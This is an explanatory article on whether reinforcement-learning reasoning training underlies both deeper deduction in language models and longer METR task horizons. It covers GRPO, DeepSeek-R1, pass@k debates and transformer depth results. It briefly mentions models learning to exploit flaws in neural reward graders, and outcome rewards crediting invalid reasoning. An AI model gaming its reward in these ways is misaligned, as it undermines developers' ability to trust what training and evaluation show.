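# Reasoning training as a common cause of deeper deduction and longer AI task horizons

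## The claim and the two measurements behind it

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) and adding it. Developers make one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the base model useful, mostly by giving it good answers to imitate or by rewarding good answers it produces itself.

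Models do better on many hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In late 2024, developers began training models directly to produce long chains of thought. They used outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks only the final result, and training makes whatever the model did in its successful attempts more likely. Reasoning training is the use of this method to teach long chains of thought, and a reasoning model is one that has had this training and thinks at length before it answers. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

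A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the scaffold, gives it tools such as a command line, runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it, often for hundreds of turns.

In the months when reasoning models appeared, models also became able to follow longer deductions, and agents began to finish tasks that take people longer. Reasoning training could explain both changes, since a long task, like a long proof, is a series of steps that depend on earlier ones. Whether it does is partly a question of what the two measurements capture.

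### How deep a deduction is

Suppose rain fell last night. If rain fell, the river rose. If the river rose, the ford closed. If the ford closed, the cart took the bridge. If the cart took the bridge, its driver paid the toll. If the driver paid the toll, the clerk wrote his name in the book. It takes five steps to deduce that the driver's name is in the book, and each step after the first uses the conclusion of the one before.

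The deduction depth of a problem is the number of such dependent steps it requires. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) defines it by a procedure that a computer can run. The procedure starts from the known facts, applies every rule that fits, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. The depth is the round in which the goal first appears, which is the fifth in this example.

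That count depends on which rules of inference the reasoner may use, so a depth figure means little unless the rules are stated with it. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) works through a chain of the same shape. If the reasoner may also join two conditionals into one ("if the river rose, the cart took the bridge"), the goal has 42 different minimal proofs, which is the number of ways to bracket a row of six items in pairs. Each proof still has five rule applications, but no single step appears in all of them. The longest run of dependent steps can also shrink from five to three, because the reasoner can join conditionals in different parts of the chain in parallel.

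Published depth labels vary a good deal in what they guarantee. Juran and colleagues checked several collections of logic problems for steps that every possible proof must contain. Problems labeled depth five had an average of 4.74 such steps in ProofWriter but 2.08 in FLD×2, where the smallest proof had about three steps. Part of that gap exists because FLD×2 counts some steps that the audit did not. Two models' scores on one benchmark are still comparable, but "depth five" may represent quite different demands on different benchmarks.

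A proof can also be long and yet easy to find. In the story of the cart, exactly one rule applies at every point, so a reasoner who keeps applying rules will reach the conclusion. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a different kind of example, using invented words so that a model cannot fall back on what it knows. Fae is inesam. Anyone inesam is both appddi and imuack. Anyone appddi is moeodf, and anyone imuack is detmi. Proving that Fae is detmi takes only two steps, but the first requires a choice between two rules, and the reasoner must look ahead to see which one leads to the goal.

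They measure this by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to determine the next correct step. Fae's problem has a lookahead of 2. A plain chain has a lookahead of 1 however long it is, so Rameshkumar and colleagues built chains of up to 1,536 links to test the effect of length separately from lookahead. Models failed on long chains too, so length makes problems harder even when there is nothing to search for.

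Models seem to differ in which of the two limits them. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) examined InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that long predates reasoning training, and found that most of its individual steps were valid. Its proofs went wrong mainly because it took a valid step that led away from the goal. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gave models formal proofs with pieces missing, including a hard set with a median length of 399 steps. For the four strongest models, proof length did not correlate with success. The paper conjectures, but does not test, that the amount of material missing from each gap made a problem hard. If that is right, a test that varies only length may miss much of what has improved in the best models.

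A model's own depth is the largest depth at which it stays accurate, as read from a curve of accuracy against depth. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave reasoning models yes-or-no problems of increasing depth, where guessing scores 50%. Most models' accuracy fell sharply after depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7's dropped between 14 and 16, and GPT-5.5's held up until 16 and declined at 20 to 22. A model's measured depth depends on the accuracy threshold chosen and on how the problems are worded. Juran and colleagues point to a planning test, Blocksworld, and a version of it that changes only the names of things. On the renamed version, the accuracy of models older than o1 fell from as much as 62.6% to under 5%.

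### How METR measures a task horizon

The second measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person about a second. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

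To measure how long tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, timed them, and paid bonuses for success and for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time. Agents then attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs), and a program marked each run as a pass or a fail.

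The last stage is to fit a curve. A note on modelling assumptions from METR (2026) sets it out most plainly. With task length t, horizon h and slope b, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The original uses natural logarithms; with base 2, b is the slope per doubling of task length. The fitted values of h and b are those that make the agent's record of passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the task horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

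For example, an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 would pass about 23% of four-hour tasks. Four hours is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and p = 1 / (1 + e^1.2). The same agent would pass about 65% of half-hour tasks, 14% of eight-hour tasks, and 80% of tasks that are about 12 minutes long. The slope is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five corresponds to a slope of almost exactly 0.6.

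The 23% is an average over tasks, and most tasks are not near it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon uses human time to rate the difficulty of tasks, and does not measure how long the agent works. METR notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. If an agent thought three times as long on every task, its horizon would not change unless it also passed more of them.

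The estimates are imprecise. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons also vary by domain, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Comparisons over time are more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that a systematic error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

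*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the data to determine how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for models than shorter ones, so a model that crosses that range gains almost four doublings of horizon from a small gain in ability. This finding matters more for a causal argument than the error bars do, because a sudden jump in that range is weaker evidence of a powerful new cause than it looks.

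METR has since revised the test because the best models had become too capable for it. Measurements above 16 hours were already unreliable with the earlier tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

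Depth and horizon are different quantities. A task can take a person four hours and involve very little deduction if the time goes on reading documentation or waiting for a program to run. On METR's tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues saw people spend between a quarter and three quarters of the time on the instructions and on how to submit. But METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Because the long tasks are chosen to have some dependence between steps, the two measures would be somewhat linked whatever caused the gains.

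### Three ways to connect the gains

The hypothesis is that if developers had left out reasoning training since late 2024 but done everything else the same, both the deduction depth and the task horizon of the leading models would have grown less.

Let R be the amount of reasoning training a model has had, D its deduction depth, and H its task horizon in doublings. In the simplest form,

D = aR + u

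H = bR + cD + v

where u and v stand for everything else that affects each ability: the size of the base model, training on agent tasks, the scaffold. Three patterns of a, b and c correspond to three stories.

- **Common cause**: a and b are positive and c is zero. Reasoning training deepens deduction and, by some other route, lengthens the horizon. It might, for example, teach a model to notice its mistakes, which would help an agent even on tasks with little logic in them.
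- **Mediation**: a and c are positive and b is zero. Reasoning training deepens deduction, and deeper deduction is what lets agents finish longer tasks.
- **Coincidence**: b and c are both zero. Reasoning training may well have deepened deduction, but the horizon grew because v grew, through some other change that developers made in the same months. (The reverse is possible too, with the horizon as the real effect and depth as the bystander.)

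Mediation also makes reasoning training a cause of both gains in the ordinary sense, and it supports the hypothesis equally well. It has a separate name because the training affects the horizon through deeper deduction. Direct and mediated effects can also occur together, in which case the total effect of a unit of reasoning training on the horizon is b + ac. Considering the pure cases separately is useful because they lead to different expectations.

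| | Common cause | Mediation | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Both rise when a developer first adds reasoning training | The horizon rises with depth or after it, never before | The rises match only where a developer made both changes at once |
| One base model, with and without reasoning training | Both rise | Both rise, and deepening deduction by other means lengthens the horizon too | At most one rises |
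| Depth and horizon among models with equal reasoning training | No correlation | Positive correlation | No correlation |
| Agent tasks that improve | Any where the new habits help, deep or shallow | Those with long chains of inference | Those that the other change affects |

Timing is the weakest of these tests because all three explanations start from the fact that the gains arrived together. The test is stronger if it also considers the amount of training. If reasoning training drives the horizon, a large increase in it should be visible in the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that large increases in reinforcement learning might bring METR's horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but he saw no very large jump. That counts against a simple proportional effect but does not rule out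 diminishing returns.

Comparing models built on the same base is much better, since it holds pretraining fixed. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and deduction tests and METR's task suite both cover the two models. A clean comparison would also need the same scaffold and the same other post-training, but the released V3 has had post-training of its own. The comparison can show that the link is a coincidence, but it cannot distinguish a common cause from mediation, because both abilities rise in either case. Distinguishing them requires changing deduction depth without changing the rest, for instance by teaching a model longer deductions through imitation and then testing it as an agent.

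A correlation between D and H does not reliably distinguish mediation from a pure common cause, even with R held fixed. The equations then give a covariance of c × Var(u) + Cov(u, v). Under a pure common cause c is zero, but Cov(u, v) almost certainly isn't, because a larger base model probably helps with both deduction and agent work. A correlation can therefore remain without any mediation. R is also hard to hold fixed, because developers seldom say how much reasoning training a model had. If a researcher only sorts models into "reasoning" and "other", differences in the amount of training within the reasoning group will produce a correlation under a common cause as readily as under mediation. A missing correlation would be more informative, though with horizons uncertain by a factor of two it could be due to noise.

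Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from before reasoning training and 32 by o1. The older model repeated a failed action in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in 2. Errors of reasoning or mental arithmetic hardly changed, at 6 and 7. This is weak evidence that reasoning training lengthens task horizons directly rather than through deeper deduction. It is weak because o1's failures came from harder tasks, and these counts can't show whether reasoning training caused the drop in repetition.

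Gains have been largest where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America, citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. This pattern fits reasoning training and one of its main rival explanations, reinforcement learning on agent tasks, equally well. According to METR's note on limits, any task a program can grade can also be used for training. METR's own test tasks are of this kind, so some of the growth in the horizon may reflect practice on similar work.

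The weak claim is that reasoning training contributed to both deeper deduction and longer task horizons. The strong claim is that it was the main cause of both, which we can take to mean that more than half of each gain would vanish without it. It makes sense to measure horizon growth in doublings. If a horizon grows from 10 minutes to 80, it doubles three times, and the strong claim holds only if reasoning training accounts for more than one and a half of those doublings. If we counted minutes instead, the cause of the last doubling would get credit for 40 of the 70 minutes gained, only because it came last.

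Even so, the shares need not add up to one. If reasoning training lengthens the horizon only when the scaffold is good enough to let an agent recover from its errors, then removing either one eliminates the gain, and both qualify as the main cause. The strong claim can therefore be true of both reasoning training and one of its rivals. It can also be true for only one of the measurements, since reasoning training could be the main cause of deeper deduction but only a contributor to longer task horizons.

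## How reinforcement learning trains long chains of thought

Reasoning training repeats one cycle thousands of times. The model writes several complete attempts at a problem, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the model's parameters.

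### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the others on the same problem. If the G attempts in a group have rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore pushes the two correct attempts up strongly and the six wrong ones down weakly. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success gets a bigger push than a common one.

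If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero.)

For each attempt, the algorithm divides the probability that the updated model would write it by the probability that the old model would. It multiplies this ratio by the attempt's advantage and adjusts the parameters to raise the average of these products over the group. A cap on the ratio limits how far one step can go, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a successful attempt contains a blunder and then a correction, training reinforces both.

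### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents the method more fully than any account from OpenAI. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The model had no worked solutions to imitate. Each training step used 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to putting the thinking between the right markers. DeepSeek chose not to have a neural network grade the reasoning, because models learn to exploit the flaws in such graders.

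Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On MATH, another set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the hardest of five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

The responses grew steadily longer during training, although no part of the reward depended on length. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on a response from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. Some of that increase may just reflect longer responses. But "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000, which suggests that how the model reasoned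 changed too.

The gain from the starting score of 15.6% probably overstates the improvement in reasoning, because base models often fail to present an answer in the expected form. In experiments on small models, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from short training runs to formatting. The released V3, which had ordinary post-training (including some reinforcement learning), scored 39.2% on the same AIME. Measured from that score, R1-Zero gained 39 points instead of 62.

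The base model had also already seen worked reasoning. DeepSeek says that some web pages in the pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it did not add them deliberately.

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to produce new training examples, fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero. The difference between V3 and R1 therefore reflects a good deal of fine-tuning on examples as well as reinforcement learning, so comparing V3 with R1-Zero better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

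### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and disclosed much less. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model to use its chain of thought. OpenAI says o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was not working. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

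OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and one against the computation used at test time. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the computation is on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computation as the last. Diminishing returns of this kind would help to explain why larger training runs in 2025 did not produce an obvious jump in METR's trend.

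OpenAI did not identify the base model, the training problems or the reward in its announcement, and it hides o1's raw chains of thought from users. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reports that observers think the training included human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. If they are right, o1's reasoning training was not purely outcome-based reinforcement learning, and its lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence of how much that method contributed.

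### Passing long reasoning to other models

A model can also learn to produce long chains of thought by imitation. In distillation, a developer collects text from a strong model (the teacher) and trains another model to predict it token by token, as in pretraining.

DeepSeek trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 800,000 examples it had used for R1. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces, which it had collected by sampling several responses to each problem and keeping only the correct ones. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the code examples about 7,400. DeepSeek made two or three passes over the examples and did no reinforcement learning of its own on the smaller models. They reasoned well and outperformed the ordinary post-trained versions of the same models.

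Distilled models are hard to classify by their training. They produce long chains of thought without undergoing reasoning training themselves, but they still depend on it because they learn from the reasoning traces of a model that underwent it.

### What the reward favors and what it ignores

R1-Zero had an incentive to check its work because errors accumulate over a long solution, though DeepSeek never instructed it to. Suppose a solution takes 20 dependent steps. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the whole chain correctly in 36% of attempts. If it also rereads its work and fixes half of its errors, it succeeds in 60%. Attempts that include rereading will then be overrepresented among the successes, and each update will make rereading more common.

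The effect is much weaker on short problems. With five steps, the same habit raises success only from 77% to 88%. Training therefore reinforces self-checking and backing out of dead ends most strongly on problems that need long deductions, provided that the model already does these things occasionally. Training doesn't penalize extra tokens below the length limit, so it can preserve a habit that helps only slightly and uses many tokens.

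The training algorithm can weaken this incentive. In PPO, an older method, the penalty for drifting from the reference model adds up with every token, which DeepSeek suggests may discourage long responses. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the reward.

The reward does not depend on whether each step is valid, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns as much as a sound argument. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics problems because they are difficult to check automatically. *Outcome rewards* do not guarantee sound reasoning, a problem that *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) discusses. The problem matters more when answers are easy to guess. A lucky guess is rare when the answer is a large number, so valid reasoning is usually the most dependable way to earn the reward. But DeepSeek's training set also had 22,000 science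 questions with four to eight options, where a blind guess is right between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

The training described for R1 also did not include tool use. R1-Zero wrote one long response to each problem, so it was never rewarded for running a command, reading the error message and trying again. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and it reports no great improvement over V3 on those tasks. Any effect this kind of reasoning training has on agents must therefore carry over from problems that don't involve taking actions.

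### Does the training add ability?

Reasoning training clearly makes models more likely to answer hard questions correctly on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it gives them abilities that the base model lacked.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly does not increase a model's reasoning capacity. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would average 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly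 solve both, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

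Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same crossover. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model already assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked only two problems.

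The way GRPO works gives a reason to expect such results. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will get a success in only about 1.6% of groups of 16. In all the other groups the advantages are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems at the edge of a model's ability are therefore the ones that teach it least. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a stronger theoretical claim, that without outside exploration ordinary training can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. (RLVR, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", is a common name for training of this kind.)

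Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, reasoning training could still deepen deduction a great deal. Suppose a base model gets each step right 80% of the time, with independent errors. In one attempt, it has at least an even chance on deductions of up to three steps. In 256 attempts, it has at least an even chance of succeeding once on deductions of up to 26 steps. Training that only made the model's best attempts reliable could therefore raise its measured depth from 3 to 26. The limit would come from the base model, so after that point further gains in depth would require better pretraining or a teacher. (Pass@k cannot test this with yes-or-no deductions, because anyone who guesses repeatedly will eventually be right.)

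### Training on composed problems

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to Yue and colleagues. The researchers wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for instance by reversing it or removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model on pairs of functions, where the output of one is the input of the other. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

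Models trained by reinforcement learning on single functions solved about 5% of three-function problems and 1% of four-function problems. Adding pairs of functions to the training raised these rates to about 30% and 15%. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs had almost no effect, and its accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%. On five-function problems, the starting model fell further behind the model trained by reinforcement learning as both were given more attempts, from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

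Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues saw a "reranking illusion". If the base model can already solve most of a test's problems given enough attempts, training puts little pressure on it to learn anything new, and averaging results over easy and hard problems hides what it does learn. In their own experiment, the gap did shrink with more attempts on one- and two-function problems. The skill also transferred to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Training on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35%, as long as the model had already learned the puzzle's basic skills.

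One reason for caution is that the first stage of training used only single functions. More than half of the starting model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the composition altogether, so reinforcement learning may partly have undone a habit that the first stage created. The gain in depth is also modest if we require 50% accuracy. The model trained only on pairs got 64% of new pairs right, so by that measure its depth rose from one function to two, the same depth it trained on.

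Other experiments also find that models extend what they practice by a few steps:

- In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined two mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58% to 78%.
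- In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved a maze of five or more steps in 512 attempts. After training on mazes of up to five steps, it could manage about six.

Training on the component skills alone is much less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined the skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for operations on data structures.

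It is less clear how much composition a model must know beforehand. Yuan and colleagues gave their Llama model no composed examples before reinforcement learning. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part algebra problems to ones with three to five parts only if the model had already seen some two-part solutions. Otherwise the model did not improve, even though it had each separate skill. Both results could be right if the Llama model had picked up some general ability to compose in pretraining, which seems likely.

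Some solution structures are also harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed a model through reinforcement learning on Countdown. The model mastered shallower solutions, which split the work evenly between two short branches, before those that form one long, lopsided chain with more dependent steps. Some of the lopsided forms remained fragile.

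### Longer training and the evidence from 2026

Another reply is that the training Yue and colleagues studied stopped too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages. At first, it mostly reinforces solutions the model already finds often, which can narrow the range of problems the model can solve. If training continues long enough, less common solutions become more likely and the range can expand.

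The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, with formatting errors set aside. But in a separate test of 29 problems that a model got right only after training, the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The first result shows that longer training helps, but not that the base model would have failed the extra problems given more attempts.

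*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others that the base model could solve, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. A stable or falling pass@256 can therefore hide new successes. When updates were restricted to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates on easier problems tended to reduce it.

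Cai and colleagues tried to keep the gains from reinforcement learning without the losses. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability, showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, whereas it fell 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. A very small amount of help from a teacher seems to have a large effect. This supports what Yue and colleagues found about ordinary reinforcement learning, and it fits their finding that distillation expanded the range of problems a model could solve when reinforcement learning did not.

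The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create new strategies without a teacher comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026, revised November). They trained a model from scratch on chains of symbol rewrites, so they knew everything it had seen. Rewarded only for the final answer, the model first became better at single rewrites and then began to merge several into one valid step. It solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

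Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model found valid compressed solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024. The effect depended on pretraining having organized the basic skills into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress. Merging steps helps with deeper deduction because a model that takes fewer, larger steps has fewer chances to make a mistake on a problem of the same depth.

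The two sides now disagree more about how often new strategies appear in normal training than about whether they can appear at all. They also predict different things about depth. If reasoning training mainly makes existing ability reliable, depth should level off as training continues and rise again when developers improve the base model. If it builds new procedures, depth should follow the depth of the training problems, and developers could keep raising it by training on longer problems as the model improves. Most of the experiments that could settle this used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than R1, and the leading developers do not publish how deep their training problems are.

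## What reasoning training did to deduction depth

Reasoning models follow longer deductions than earlier models. Part of this gain comes from writing out more steps, which any language model can do to some extent, and part comes from the training itself. Separating the two requires knowing how long a deduction a model can follow without writing any steps.

### Why written steps help

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer works on every position in the text at once, so a single pass can do a lot of work in parallel. But each layer can build only on the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another in a single pass, each using the result of the one before.

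Writing tokens gets around this limit because the model adds each token to the text and runs all its layers again. A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 layers of dependent work before its first token. If it writes 1,000 tokens before answering, the limit rises to about 60,000. In the story of the cart, a model that has written "the ford closed" can start its next pass from there instead of working forward from the rain again.

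*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) turns this idea into a theorem about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve if it writes out T steps. Without written steps, it can solve only problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path through the circuit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) concludes that models should need a chain of thought for tasks that benefit from a lot of serial computation.

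The number of written steps also matters. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer gains little if its steps grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, which would mean about ten extra steps for an input a thousand times as long. Making the model wider is not a practical substitute either. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer does gain power if its steps grow in proportion to the input's length. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer needs a number of written steps proportional to k to follow k links in a row. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer of fixed size can in principle compute anything a computer can, given a suitable prompt and enough written steps.

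These results give a reason to expect that training that lengthens chains of thought will deepen deduction. But they concern what some transformer could compute as problems grow without limit. They do not show whether training will find such a transformer, or at what depth a particular model will fail.

### Deduction without written steps

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* measures how much a model can deduce in one pass. The researchers trained small transformers on problems made of facts and if-then rules, up to depth 6, and had them either answer at once or write out the proof first. On one family of test problems, a model with 8 layers was right 86% of the time when it answered at once and 97% when it wrote the proof. With 48 layers, immediate answers were as accurate as those with a proof. On problems of depth 7 to 12, deeper than any in training,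 immediate answers were still less accurate even with 128 layers, at 93% compared with 98% for those with a proof.

The number of layers a deduction needs depends on how many conditions each rule has. If every rule has a single condition, a model can merge rules in pairs. For example, "if rain fell, the river rose" and "if the river rose, the ford closed" become "if rain fell, the ford closed". Each round of merging doubles the length of chain that one rule covers, so five steps take three rounds. If rules have several conditions, merging quickly produces too many combinations, and the model has to derive new facts one step at a time. Measurements inside the 8-layer model are consistent with this explanation. The number of layers before the answer became readable was close to the logarithm of the number of steps with one-condition rules, and about equal to the number of steps with three-condition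 rules.

With special training, a model can search much further ahead in one pass. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the next step of a proof immediately, gradually raising the lookahead, or the amount of search each step required. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, reached 98% accuracy on problems with a lookahead of up to 256. When trained on the full range of difficulty from the start, it stalled at about 45%. Merging rules could explain how the model searches further ahead than it has layers, since a lookahead of 256 is only eight doublings. Progress slowed as training went on, and the fitted curve levels off at a lookahead of about 324.

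That result took long training on one kind of problem, and ordinary models do far worse. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* also covers open models with about 30 billion parameters, whose immediate answers to the same family of problems were no better than chance from depth 2 onward. When allowed to write out its steps, Qwen3 stayed above 90% accuracy through depth 6. Written steps therefore make a very large difference to a model that can use them. But Qwen3 had already had reinforcement learning, so this comparison does not show how much a model without reasoning training would gain.

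### Comparing models with and without reasoning training

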